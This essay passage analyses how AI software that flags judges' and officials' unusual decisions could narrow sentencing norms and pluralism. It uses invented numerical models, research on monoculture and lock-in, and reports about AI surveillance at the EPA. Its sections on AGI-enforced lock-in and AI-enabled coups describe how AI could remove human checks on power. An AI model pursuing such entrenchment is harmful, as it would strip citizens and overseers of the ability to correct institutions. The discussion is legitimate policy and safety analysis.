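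So the norm should settle, but a stable norm isn't necessarily a good one. Stability only means that the software predicts the decisions made under its influence as well as it can. Near-perfect predictions could mean that the judges agree with the norm or that they have stopped resisting it. Perdomo and colleagues also show that a stable model can be close to the best possible one, but they compare models by losses such as prediction error, which don't measure whether the sentences are just.

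### A model of the loop

Suppose the norm for a certain theft is 36 months, and judges come to believe that 18 months is enough (these figures are invented). Let x be the judges' average conviction about the right sentence, m the norm and a the average sentence they actually give. The conformity formula says that a = (x + λm) / (1 + λ). Once a year, the software moves the norm by a fraction α of the gap between it and the actual sentences:

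new norm = m + α(a − m)

Because a − m equals (x − m) / (1 + λ), the gap between conviction and norm shrinks each year by the factor

1 − α / (1 + λ)

This example uses α = 0.2, which is roughly right if a fifth of the data is new each year. Without pressure to conform (λ = 0), judges give 18 months immediately. The norm drops to 32.4 months after one year and about 20 after ten, and the gap between the norm and 18 months halves about every three years. At λ = 4, judges give 32.4 months in the first year, so the norm only falls to 35.3. After ten years it is still 30 months, and the gap takes 17 years to halve.

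In this model, monitoring alone delays change without preventing it. Even at λ = 4, the norm falls to about 20 months after 50 years. But if the court sentences 100 such thieves a year, then before the change is complete they will serve a total of about 3,000 more years in prison than the judges consider right.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a much more general setting. Hardt assumes that outcomes depend partly on the model and partly on a "stable signal" that the model can't influence. If clicks on a website depend 90% on how prominently a model displays an item and 10% on the item's quality, a repeatedly retrained model will still eventually rank items by quality. In the theft example, the judges' conviction is the stable signal, and at λ = 4 it has a weight of 20% in each sentence.

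Keeping old data greatly slows the process. Suppose the court starts with five years of 36-month sentences and adds each new year's sentences without deleting any. The gap then takes five years to halve at λ = 0 and nearly 170 years at λ = 4. The norm in a service with a database as large as Kazakhstan's could therefore change very slowly unless the service gives old decisions less weight.

Hardt also shows how to work backwards from successive models to the signal. In the theft example at λ = 4, the norm falls by 0.72 months in the first year and 0.69 in the second. The second fall is 96% of the first, and a court could use this ratio to calculate that its judges really favour 18 months. But the two falls differ by less than a day, so in practice ordinary variation between cases would hide the difference.

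### When judges' convictions change too

The delay becomes a permanent loss if judges' own views drift towards the norm while the norm is moving towards them. New judges may learn what sentence a theft deserves from the software and from colleagues who follow it. If judges serve for 25 years, 4% are replaced each year. If every new judge believes in the current norm, the average view moves towards the norm by a fraction β = 0.04 of the gap each year. Training could have the same effect on judges who stay.

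The norm and the conviction now meet somewhere in between. The share of the original gap that the norm covers is

α / (α + β(1 + λ))

At λ = 0, the norm makes 83% of the change that judges originally wanted and ends at 21 months. At λ = 4, it makes only 50% of that change and ends at 27 months. By then, judges sincerely believe that 27 months is right.

| λ | Years for the gap to halve if convictions stay fixed | Share of the change completed if β = 0.04 | Final norm |
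|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 83% | 21 months |
| 1 | 7 | 71% | 23 months |
| 4 | 17 | 50% | 27 months |
| 9 | 34 | 33% | 30 months |

A supervisor could easily mistake this loss for success. At λ = 4, the gap now halves in about eight years instead of 17, because the judges are shifting as well as the norm. Alerts become rarer, the software's predictions improve, and judges would say in a survey that they are content with the sentences they give.

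#### How much depends on the assumptions

Nobody seems to have measured α, β or λ in a real court, so the percentages are only illustrations. The model also treats λ as constant, though it might fall if the software makes obvious mistakes. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of later research, includes work on how inaccurate predictions can reduce people's trust in a model and so reduce its influence.

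The value of β is especially doubtful. The response to *Booker* suggests that years of mandatory guidelines did not persuade all US federal judges. New judges also bring views from outside. If each generation of recruits is more lenient than the last, judges' views could move away from the norm instead of towards it.

Even a weak outside influence makes the loss temporary. Suppose the public continues to favour 18 months, and each year the judges' convictions move 2% of the way towards the public's view. With β still at 0.04, the norm eventually reaches 18 months. It covers nine-tenths of the distance in about 40 years at λ = 0 and a little over 200 years at λ = 4. A delay of two centuries would still be bad, but whether the loss is permanent depends on whether anyone outside the court still holds the old conviction.

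### The acceptable range can shrink as well

The software may also recalculate how much variation is normal. If judges move towards the norm, the residual standard deviation s falls, and the same departure in months gets a higher score the following year.

Recalculating the norm from monitored decisions could be harmless or serious. Suppose judges' views of the right sentence for a type of case have a standard deviation of 6 months, and the software flags any sentence more than two standard deviations from the norm. If the judges beyond that limit move just inside it and nobody else changes, the standard deviation of the sentences they all give falls to about 5.8 months after the first recalculation and eventually settles at about 5.7.

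The outcome can be very different if superiors see every judge's score and judges try to keep theirs low. The pressure on a judge then depends on the gap divided by s, so the same gap puts more pressure on a judge as s shrinks. If λ starts at 0.2, the spread of sentences settles at 4.3 months. If it starts at 0.3, each recalculation makes the next one stricter, and the spread falls to 4.6 months, then 4.0, and then 1.3 after ten recalculations. The tipping point in this model is λ = 0.25, which is mild pressure. Real sentences would never become identical, because the software always misses some facts that affect them, but a court that began with mild pressure could end up with a much narrower range of sentences than anyone had chosen.

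### Norms that superiors set

A norm learned from practice changes slowly because judges have to depart from it first, and the pressure to follow it discourages them. Superiors can change a norm much faster by announcing a new one, because the same pressure then moves judges toward it. Suppose judges have always given 36 months and agree with that sentence, and the court's leaders decide that the norm is now 18. At λ = 4, the average sentence falls to 21.6 months in the first year, which is 80% of the change the leaders wanted. At λ = 0, it doesn't fall at all.

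Judges' own convictions would follow much more slowly, moving only 15% of the way in four years at β = 0.04. If new leaders then withdrew the norm, judges free to follow their convictions would go back to about 33 months.

The US immigration courts resemble this second kind of system, although they used no AI. Asylum grants recently collapsed much faster than a norm learned from past decisions would usually allow. Monitoring is only one of several possible causes, but the collapse shows how quickly decisions can change when the people in charge want them to.

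The Justice Department also replaced judges on a scale far larger than a β of 0.04. If most of the new judges share the department's views, withdrawing the memo on outliers would not bring back the old grant rate. But a future administration could appoint different judges and issue different precedents, probably just as fast. An imposed norm like this may swing back and forth between governments, and it would become permanent only if the same people stayed in control.

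The two kinds of norm can also combine, so that the data preserve a policy the government has abandoned. Suppose a later government let immigration judges decide freely again but gave them software trained on the decisions of 2026. At the grant rate of June 2026, an average applicant would have a predicted 5.5% chance of asylum. If the software flagged any decision when the predicted chance of the opposite outcome was above 95%, it would flag a grant to anyone whose case looked even slightly worse than average.

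### Software that nobody updates

In *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof worries about software that stops learning once a court installs it. Judges pick up new social norms during their lives, and new judges replace those who retire, but someone has to retrain software. Without a legal duty to update it often, and a budget for doing so, she expects courts' software to lag behind current norms. Inertia and lobbying could make it as hard to change as written law. She imagines a "technological deep state" that frustrates a new administration's policies.

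In the model, this is the case of α = 0. The norm stays at 36 months whatever judges do, and if β is above zero, their convictions gradually return to 36 as well, so the new view disappears. At the other extreme, a court could set α to 1 and calculate its norm from the previous year's sentences alone. At λ = 4, the norm would then complete 83% of the change, as much as it would at α = 0.2 with no pressure to conform. But a norm based on a single year would be unreliable for rare crimes.

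Even a simple rule can have very different effects depending on who turns it into code. Crootof describes an experiment in which programmers automated the enforcement of speed limits. For the same driving, programs written to follow the letter of the law issued an average of about 498 tickets, while those written to follow its intent issued an average of 1.5. A city that bought one of these programs might use it for years without realizing how much the programmers had decided.

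Human judges could overrule outdated software, but Crootof doubts that they would do so often enough. Overrides are meant for exceptional cases, whereas a change in social norms can make the software wrong about ordinary ones. She also accepts that some permanence is useful. Societies adopt constitutions to make certain rules hard to change, and a court might reasonably want to protect a norm against racial discrimination in the same way. Software has become much easier to update since she wrote in 2019, but someone still has to decide to update it.

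### Courts that share a supplier

The loop could also spread from one court to others. Suppose judges in one province favour 24 months for a certain burglary and judges in another favour 36. If each province calculates its own norm, monitoring doesn't change either province's average. If both buy software with a pooled norm of 30 months, then at λ = 4 their judges will give 28.8 and 31.2 months. The gap between the provinces falls from 12 months to 2.4, although the national average stays the same and no legislature has voted for uniformity.

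Researchers use the term *algorithmic monoculture* when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either firm's own ranking. The paper proves that, under fairly general conditions, the algorithm can be the best choice for each firm, yet when both use it they hire worse people on average than if both had used their own rankings. This happens because the firm that hires second benefits from a ranking independent of the first firm's, and it loses that benefit when both use the algorithm.

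Courts don't compete for defendants, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. But an appeal is a second opinion. Suppose a trial court and an appeal court each overlook a serious error in 10% of cases. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the error in 1% of cases. If the same software guides both courts and they make the same mistakes, both miss it in 10%.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of comparison to measure *outcome homogenization*. The measure is the share of people whom every decision-maker fails, divided by the share expected if the failures were independent. It equals 10 in the example of the two courts. In the paper's experiments, training systems on the same data reliably increased homogenization. Building them on the same foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed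 effects, depending on how developers adapted it. This suggests that courts could share a general model and still keep different norms, as long as each used its own data.

#### Would different suppliers help?

Buying AI monitors from several companies may give less variety than it seems to. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

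In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. Spiro found no clear sign that the models had influenced people on a forecasting website after ChatGPT appeared, but this is only weakly reassuring. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. The site's forecasters were also far more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy them.

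These correlations depend on the baseline. Models may all fail the same questions because those questions are hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) adjusts for difficulty and finds that much of the apparent excess agreement disappears, and some of it becomes slight disagreement. But this adjustment can also hide real similarity. OpenAI's models probably have a lot in common, yet when compared only with each other, they did not seem correlated at all, because the questions they all got wrong looked difficult. Likewise, if every court used the same software, agreement on a sentence could look like proof that the case was easy.

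Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think the dangers of monoculture have been exaggerated. They observe that if 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without a job however many algorithms the employers use. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) is also reassuring about hiring, because it finds a limit to how much a market of the kind it models can lose.

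The argument about jobs doesn't apply to asylum or disability benefits, because the number of places isn't fixed. Hedden and Raghavan themselves note that if each employer hired everyone above a certain score, a person would have a better chance with several algorithms than with one. Courts are more like those employers, though most claimants can't try another court. Hedden and Raghavan do take seriously the objection that a single algorithm loses information and tends to favour familiar options over uncertain ones. Combining several algorithms into one could solve much of this in theory, but they are unsure whether it would be feasible.

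Shared software could also make judges' reasons more alike, even if their sentences still differ. Slaw's *Resisting the Echo Chamber* reports research showing that essays by different language models use a smaller range of arguments than essays by people. The column is about judges who use AI to write judgments, not monitoring. But if a court compares new judgments with earlier ones drafted with AI, an argument that the models rarely produce will look more unusual than before.

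### Why less communication can help

In computer simulations published in 2007, the philosopher Kevin Zollman found that a group of researchers can be more likely to reach the truth if its members share fewer of their results. The simulated researchers choose between an established method and a new one that is slightly better, though they don't know this. Each uses whichever method looks better so far and shares the results with colleagues in their network. If everyone sees every result, a few unlucky early ones can persuade the whole group to abandon the new method, and then nobody produces the evidence that would correct the mistake. In a sparser network, some researchers don't see those results right away, so they keep testing the new method. The group takes longer to agree but is more often right.

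Suppose that shorter sentences reduce reoffending, but a small trial has a 20% chance of suggesting the opposite. If one province runs a trial and the rest follow its result, there is a 20% chance that every province will reject shorter sentences. If three provinces run separate trials before looking at each other's results, the chance that all three are misled is 0.8%. Software that flags short sentences in every province would discourage such trials.

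Later simulations by Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor showed that Zollman's effect is limited to fairly difficult problems, where the two methods are hard to tell apart or there is little data. Sentencing research may well be such a problem. His result also assumes that one method is better, so it applies to questions such as which sentence prevents more crime, but not to how much mercy a thief deserves.

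### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of feedback between people and chatbots. In the model, one AI adviser and many users try to estimate an unknown quantity. The users continually gather their own evidence. The AI learns from their stated beliefs, and they learn from the AI without realizing that its answer already contains their earlier opinions. They therefore count the same evidence twice, and the AI then learns from their inflated confidence.

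The group becomes certain of a false answer if the number of users, multiplied by the AI's trust in them and by their trust in the AI, is above 1. With 100 users, trust slightly above 0.1 in each direction is enough, where 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value.

Hardt's basic model and the model by Qiu and colleagues both combine feedback with fresh evidence, but their results differ because they weight the fresh evidence differently. In Hardt's model, it always has the same weight. In the model by Qiu and colleagues, confidence grows exponentially above the threshold, so each new piece of evidence matters less than the last. Hardt's results for language models show how much fresh evidence is needed to remove errors. If each new model learns from a mixture of human text and the previous model's output, its errors eventually disappear only if the yearly shares of human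 text add up to infinity. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet this condition, but with shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, 29% of the original error remains forever.

For a court, the equivalent danger is that judges defer more to the norm each year as it becomes better established. Suppose λ starts at 4 in the theft example and 1 + λ grows by 10% a year. The norm then stops moving at about 29.5 months, even if the judges always believe that 18 months is right. There is little evidence about whether deference grows like this, and Virginia's risk scores lost influence over time.

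Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model held opinions on four topics, including population decline, and repeatedly consulted an "authority" that summarized the group's views. On all four, the opinions converged near one extreme. But the researchers had told the copies how much to trust the authority, so the simulation shows how lock-in could happen, not how people would behave.

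Their real-world evidence comes from 837,989 ChatGPT conversations by 167,062 users over about a year. They measured the variety of concepts related to morality, politics and religion in the users' messages. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a GPT model. But over the whole period, variety fell among messages to GPT-4 and rose among messages to GPT-3.5. When they followed individual heavy users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

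Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and acknowledge that something else may have changed at the same time. People may also write about fewer moral topics because they have found new practical uses for a chatbot, without their values changing. The researchers recommend randomized experiments. A court system could run a fairly direct one by updating the norm every year in half of its courts, freezing it in the other half, and comparing how quickly sentencing responds the next time judges' opinions change.

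## Whether narrower decisions could lead to a permanent loss of pluralism

A court whose judges have all drifted towards the same sentence for theft can drift back if people outside it still hold the old view. The loss would be permanent only if those people also disappeared or lost every means of influencing the court. That is a much bigger claim than any about how alerts affect sentences. Such a loss would matter only if the old view was worth keeping.

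### Why a lost view might matter

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument for protecting unpopular opinions. Such an opinion may be true, or may contain part of the truth that the accepted view lacks. Even if it is false, people who never have to answer it forget why they believe the opposite. Mill also wanted people to be free to try "experiments in living", since nobody can tell which ways of life are good until someone tries them.

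Mill's argument fits judges imperfectly because he was mostly defending people who experiment with their own lives. A judge who tries an 18-month sentence experiments with the thief's life and perhaps with the next victim's safety. So the argument supports a judge's freedom to argue for shorter sentences more clearly than the freedom to impose them. But Mill also thought that central government should collect and share the results of local experiments, rather than allow only its own. A court could similarly use deviation flags to follow up unusual sentences and see how they turned out.

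In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill points out that past societies accepted practices such as slavery that now seem monstrous, and argues that the present generation would have to be very lucky to be the first without a serious moral blind spot. Since people can't easily see their own blind spots, they have a reason to preserve some views that currently look wrong. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill adds that moral progress often depends on open debate, and perhaps on new generations who form their own views. A court where recruits learn the right sentence from the software would have less debate and fewer recruits who form their own views.

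However, less variety can also be progress. In 1800 some courts enforced the ownership of human beings and others refused to, and hardly anyone regrets that this disagreement is over. The United States has made its ban on slavery very hard to reverse, since repealing it would normally take two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Mill himself thought the law should not enforce contracts in which people sell themselves into slavery. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, also think lasting stability could be good if it protected basic human rights. They suggest that an institution could resist all changes except a few kinds that people endorse, such as those made through democratic votes and moral reflection.

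Legislators banned slavery after decades of public argument and a civil war, and the ban survives although anyone may still argue against it. By contrast, nobody voted for the 36-month sentencing norm that the software learned, and it may survive only because judges who disagree don't want to write memorandums. The case for making some values hard to reverse therefore doesn't justify protecting whatever norm the software learns.

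### What lock-in requires

Finnveden and colleagues say that a feature of the future becomes locked in when it was previously quite uncertain and only a much smaller range of outcomes remains likely. The world's values would be locked in if every powerful group held values from that smaller range and was very unlikely to adopt any others. A court that settles on a 27-month sentence for theft falls far short of locking in the world's values.

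They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, would make such a state possible. An institution run by AGI could pursue a fixed goal for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. They argue only that this is feasible, and say much less about how likely anyone is to do it.

The institution would first need a goal that doesn't change. Written constitutions last a long time, but nobody can ask the founders about problems they never imagined. An AGI that understood the founders' values could answer such questions, and the institution could store exact copies of it in many places. If the working copies seemed to be drifting from those values, the institution could start up a stored copy and ask it for a ruling. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret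 the US Constitution.

The institution would also need to enforce the goal. Rulers today have to rely on people with aims of their own, but AGI could run the offices, the police and the army. Finally, the arrangement would last only if no outside force were strong enough to undo it. This could be the case if one power dominated the world, or if defence became so much easier than attack that nobody could conquer anyone else.

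Even people who take lock-in seriously have found the case for it incomplete. Holden Karnofsky listed it among the weakest points of his argument that this could be the most important century in history. In his Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"*, he called his coverage of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and said it had no in-depth technical report behind it. Riedel, whose informal notes he had linked to, then co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, which is much more thorough. Finnveden and colleagues still acknowledge in it that they can't rule out every way an AI's values might drift.

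### Which of these conditions monitoring supplies

A saved copy of a sentencing model will give the same prediction in 500 years as it does today, so monitoring could supply something like a fixed goal. But a model trained on burglaries can't assess a new kind of crime. A language model that compares judges' reasons with written principles would work better for new crimes. In either case, someone has to decide to freeze the norm, because a norm that the court keeps recalculating will change, if slowly.

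Monitoring detects departures, but enforcement still depends on a court president acting on them, and court presidents retire, change their minds and sometimes sympathize with the judge. China's platforms partly address this by also recording which leaders ignore flags. Whoever reads those records must then act on them, and the people at the top have no superior who could be alerted if they don't.

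Against outside forces, a court's alerts do nothing at all. If parliament halves the penalty for theft, the software can't prevent it.

Monitoring might still be an early step towards lock-in, because a regime does not need to meet all the conditions for lock-in at once. MacAskill describes a government that can secure its power for only 10 years but uses those years to secure another 20, and then another 40. He calls the point at which this process becomes self-sustaining "lock-in escape velocity".

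Whether a regime reaches that point depends on how quickly its risk of failure falls. Suppose it has a 10% chance of losing power in each period, and that the first period lasts ten years and each later one is twice as long as the last. After ten periods, or about 10,000 years, it has a 35% chance of having survived, and eventually it will almost certainly fall. But if the risk also halves each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the regime has an 81% chance of lasting forever. To make a regime permanent, monitoring would therefore have to keep reducing its risk of losing power, since a one-time improvement in obedience would only postpone its end.

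### The gradual route

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control of their institutions without a coup or a sudden leap in AI. It argues that states serve their citizens partly because they depend on them. A government that needs people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars has a reason to keep them educated and reasonably content. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. If AI did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue, other states could become less responsive too. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI which laws to pass and what existing laws meant.

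Officials' discretion is one of the ties that Kulveit and colleagues expect to weaken. Even a rigid law reaches citizens through officials who decide how to apply it. Kulveit and colleagues mainly have in mind AI that replaces these officials. Monitoring keeps officials in their jobs but could make them easier to replace.

Suppose benefit officials at first disagree with the software on 15% of claims, but after several years of alerts they disagree on only 3%. The finance ministry may reasonably ask why it pays thousands of people who almost always give the software's answer. Their agreement is poor evidence that the software is right, because their decisions shifted towards its answers over those years. But the savings from employing fewer officials are easy to calculate, and if the agency stops hiring to make them, it will eventually have few people left who can decide a claim without the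 software.

The pressure to go this far is probably weaker in courts than in business. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep humans in charge to lose to firms that don't, whereas a slow court has no competitor that could put it out of business. But courts still face pressure from backlogs and budgets, and governments may also like AI because it doesn't challenge them out of personal conviction.

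The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios treat people as onlookers. He says Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the problem but none that limits it. Disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organized resistance, from the Luddites who broke textile machinery in 1811–1812 to the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. Jedlička adds that AI threatens many highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing than earlier displaced workers. He also finds it implausible that a loss of pluralism would be global and permanent, because the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI very differently.

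The point about different countries seems to me to be the stronger of the two, though it needs a qualification.

Resistance often fails, and Jedlička accepts that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to help states predict and stop unrest. Differences between countries are a stronger reason to expect pluralism to last, but they could shrink if, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, governments that keep humans in charge fall behind those that don't.

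### The deliberate route

Rulers need other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in August 1991, members of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check, because a small group that controlled enough capable AI systems would no longer need soldiers and officials to cooperate. They are mainly concerned with AI replacing these people, but monitoring could weaken the check sooner, while people still do the work, by helping rulers find those who might refuse.

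Suppose an illegal order needs the cooperation of 20 officials, and any one of them can stop it by refusing (all figures are invented). If each has a 10% chance of refusing, independently of the others, the order has a 12% chance of being carried out. Now suppose the ruler has 1,000 officials to choose from, of whom 100 would refuse. Software flags half of these 100 and a tenth of the other 900, and the ruler dismisses all 140. Only 50 of the remaining 860 would refuse, or 5.8%, and the chance that the order is carried out rises to 30%.

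Nearly two-thirds of the people dismissed would have obeyed. A court that wanted fair alerts would find this error rate unacceptable, but a ruler who can easily hire replacements may not care. Monitoring software can therefore be useful for a purge long before it is accurate enough for honest supervision.

The example probably overstates how well such software would work. Many people don't know whether they would refuse an order until they get one, and those who do know can keep quiet. Refusals also tend to spread, so one remaining refuser may be enough to encourage others.

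Governments also have a legitimate interest in obedience. Voters can't change policy if officials block every lawful decision they dislike, and disobedience can be wrong, as when an official refuses to pay benefits to an unpopular minority. But software that measures hostility to a leader can't distinguish an official who would obstruct a lawful policy from one who would refuse only an unlawful order.

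#### Reports from the Environmental Protection Agency

In April 2025, the Reuters article *Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on federal workers, sources say* described what might be an early case. DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team under Elon Musk, was allegedly using AI to search the communications of US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) staff for hostility to Trump or Musk. Two people said Trump appointees had told EPA managers this, and that the software covered Microsoft Teams. One manager reportedly warned staff to be careful what they said, typed and did.

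Reuters could not confirm that anyone was using the software. The White House, DOGE and Musk did not respond to its questions. After publication, the EPA said it was exploring AI to make the agency more efficient, but denied using it for personnel decisions made "in concert with DOGE". It did not say whether it was using AI to watch its staff. In March 2026, Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), a group that supports environmental officials, requested the relevant records, including any dashboards that scored employees on "ideological neutrality". According to PEER (2026), the agency had still not explained in detail how it had set up its AI systems or whether it used them in personnel decisions.

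The allegation remains unproven, and it concerns monitoring what officials write to one another, not checking their decisions. But if staff believed the warning, they may have become more cautious whether or not the software existed.

The EPA could find its open critics without AI. On June 30, 2025, hundreds of current and former staff published a letter criticizing the agency's leadership, and within days the agency put on leave 139 employees who had signed it. A spokeswoman said the agency had zero tolerance for officials "unlawfully undermining, sabotaging, and undercutting" the agenda Americans had voted for, according to Bloomberg Government's *EPA Puts 139 Employees on Leave Who Criticized Leadership* (2025). The agency also said the letter was misleading.

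House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats (2026), political opponents of the administration, wrote that the day after publication a senior official had received a list of 215 signatories, colour-coded to show which ones probably still worked at the agency. They said the agency's own lawyers had advised against punishing anyone, and that the agency eventually dismissed at least 16 people. The agency's head, Lee Zeldin, told Congress that he had acted on the advice of counsel. Outsiders can supply names too. Bogardus (2026), in *Trump ally offered Zeldin dirt on EPA staff*, reports that an analyst at a Trump-aligned think tank offered to give Zeldin the names of certain employees.

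AI would make the most difference in finding people who had never signed anything and had only complained to a colleague. Existing technology could do this. In August 2025 the EPA introduced an AI prompt to flag phrases such as "climate crisis" in funding proposals that don't fit the administration's priorities, according to E&E News' *EPA taps AI to assess whether earmarked projects meet Trump priorities* (2025). That tool checks projects, but similar software could just as easily search an official's draft decisions.

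### What could bring lost views back

Of the forces that could reverse this narrowing, monitoring most directly weakens appeals. An appeal court can approve an unusual sentence only if a lower judge has imposed one. If judges stop imposing 18-month sentences, prosecutors have none to challenge, and the appeal court has no chance to rule that 18 months was reasonable. A defendant can still appeal against a 36-month sentence as too harsh, but the appeal judges may have the same software.

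Legislation is much harder to weaken, and monitoring may even help it, since alerts also push reluctant judges to follow a norm that parliament has changed. However, legislators may see less reason to act because they will no longer have examples of judges who decided differently.

Elections can replace legislators and the people who appoint judges, and alerts about theft sentences don't threaten elections. The deliberate route is most dangerous when it targets the officials who register voters, count ballots and rule on disputed results. If a government could identify and remove the officials who would refuse to falsify a count, it would become harder to vote out.

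Differences between jurisdictions probably do the most to prevent a worldwide loss of pluralism. Suppose 20 legal systems each have an even chance of abandoning a certain view this century. If their choices are independent, the chance that all 20 abandon it is about one in a million. If they all follow the same norm, it is one in two. These differences also let people see when life is better elsewhere. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that contact with richer and happier countries led Soviet party members to lose faith in their own system. Monitoring within one country doesn't weaken this influence, but shared software or a single dominant power could.

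New generations are a less certain source of change. Caplan considers succession the main cause of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China, but Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. In courts, monitoring could influence who applies as well as what recruits learn. A law graduate who wants to use independent judgment may choose another career if judges spend their days answering alerts.

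People outside office are the hardest for a court to influence. Scholars, campaigners and retired judges can keep an idea alive for decades, as many opponents of slavery did, without triggering alerts in a system that monitors officials. They can't show how the idea works by deciding cases, so change may come more slowly. To silence them, a government would have to monitor the whole population rather than just its own officials.

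### How large is the risk?

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century. Variance here measures how widely possible futures differ in how good they are, so he thinks events in the next few decades will settle much of what is still open. He attributes most of the fall to causes other than human extinction or AI taking power from humanity. But his figure covers all of these other causes together, including space settlement and immortal rulers, with no separate estimate for monitoring.

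Any estimate of the probability that monitoring alone leads to a permanent loss of pluralism would be a guess. Suppose the first four links of the chain, from flagging decisions to recalculating the norm, each have a 50% chance. If the last link, that nothing ever reopens the norm, has a 10% chance, the probability of the whole chain is about 0.6%. If it has a 1% chance, the probability is about 0.06%. The result depends mostly on this last link, and sentencing data provide almost no evidence about it.

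The chain also leaves out monitoring's contribution to lock-in that starts in some other way. If a small group had a 2% chance of permanently seizing power, and using AI to monitor officials' loyalty raised that chance to 2.2%, the added 0.2 percentage points could easily exceed the risk from ordinary courts drifting towards their own averages.

#### Compared with replacing officials

Replacing officials with AI would be a more powerful route to lock-in. In the example of the illegal order, dismissing the flagged officials raised the order's chance of success from 12% to 30%. If the ruler instead replaced 15 of the 20 officials with obedient software and left the other five alone, the chance would be 59%.

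In *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy*, Winter expects that replacing human judges with AI would also move power from the courts to the legislature. AI judges would have less democratic legitimacy, so legislators would write more specific rules and leave judges less discretion. Winter also discusses the legal scholar Andrew Michaels's fear that the wider community of lawyers and law professors would shrink, leaving fewer people to notice abuses of power. Winter is less worried about this, because public attention could shift from individual cases to the laws themselves. A court that uses AI only to monitor its judges keeps those judges and most of that community.

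Monitoring also keeps human decision-makers, who may still disagree with the norm. US federal judges changed their sentencing within a year of the guidelines becoming advisory, because many had never accepted them. If a norm were relaxed in the same way, an AI judge would have no dissenting views to act on unless its designers had given it some. A new government could retrain an AI judge quickly, so a bad norm would be easier to remove, but only if the people who wanted the change could still win power.

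Monitoring human decision-makers is worse than replacing them in one respect, because it is harder to see. If a government replaced its judges with software, everyone would know and many would object. When an alert prompts a judge to raise a draft sentence from eighteen months to three years, the judgment still has a human signature, and the defendant may never learn of the earlier draft.

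## Legal limits and designs that protect dissent

Monitoring would be easier to see if suppliers had to register the software. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires this for some systems, but software that looks for unusual decisions may be exempt from nearly all of the Act's other rules. In 2019, France made it a crime to profile named judges from their published decisions. Courts can also protect dissent without new laws by changing who sees the software's alerts and what happens afterwards.

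### The EU's exception for deviation detectors

Apart from its bans, the AI Act's strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists uses that normally count as high-risk, such as helping judges interpret the law, deciding who gets benefits, and evaluating staff. Suppliers must ensure that these systems work accurately and that a human oversees them.

Some systems on the list can be exempt from these duties. The European Commission's *Article 6* gives four conditions, any one of which can take a system out of the high-risk class. Condition (c) in Article 6(3) covers software "intended to detect decision-making patterns or deviations from prior decision-making patterns", provided it is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

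The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, illustrate condition (c) with a teacher's grades. Suppose a teacher normally gives top marks to a fifth of the class but gives them to half this year. Once the teacher has finished marking, software could flag the change, and someone could look at the papers again. The software in this example compares the teacher's marks with the teacher's own record, so it would not flag a teacher who has always been generous. But condition (c) doesn't specify whose earlier decisions count. If the software used colleagues' marks instead, it could flag the generous teacher every year.

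The exception is based on the idea that a check after a decision doesn't materially influence it. I think this underestimates how much people adjust their decisions in anticipation of checks. Tennis officials changed their calls before anyone challenged them, and a teacher who expects an alert may give fewer top marks. The software would then find nothing unusual, so there would be no human review.

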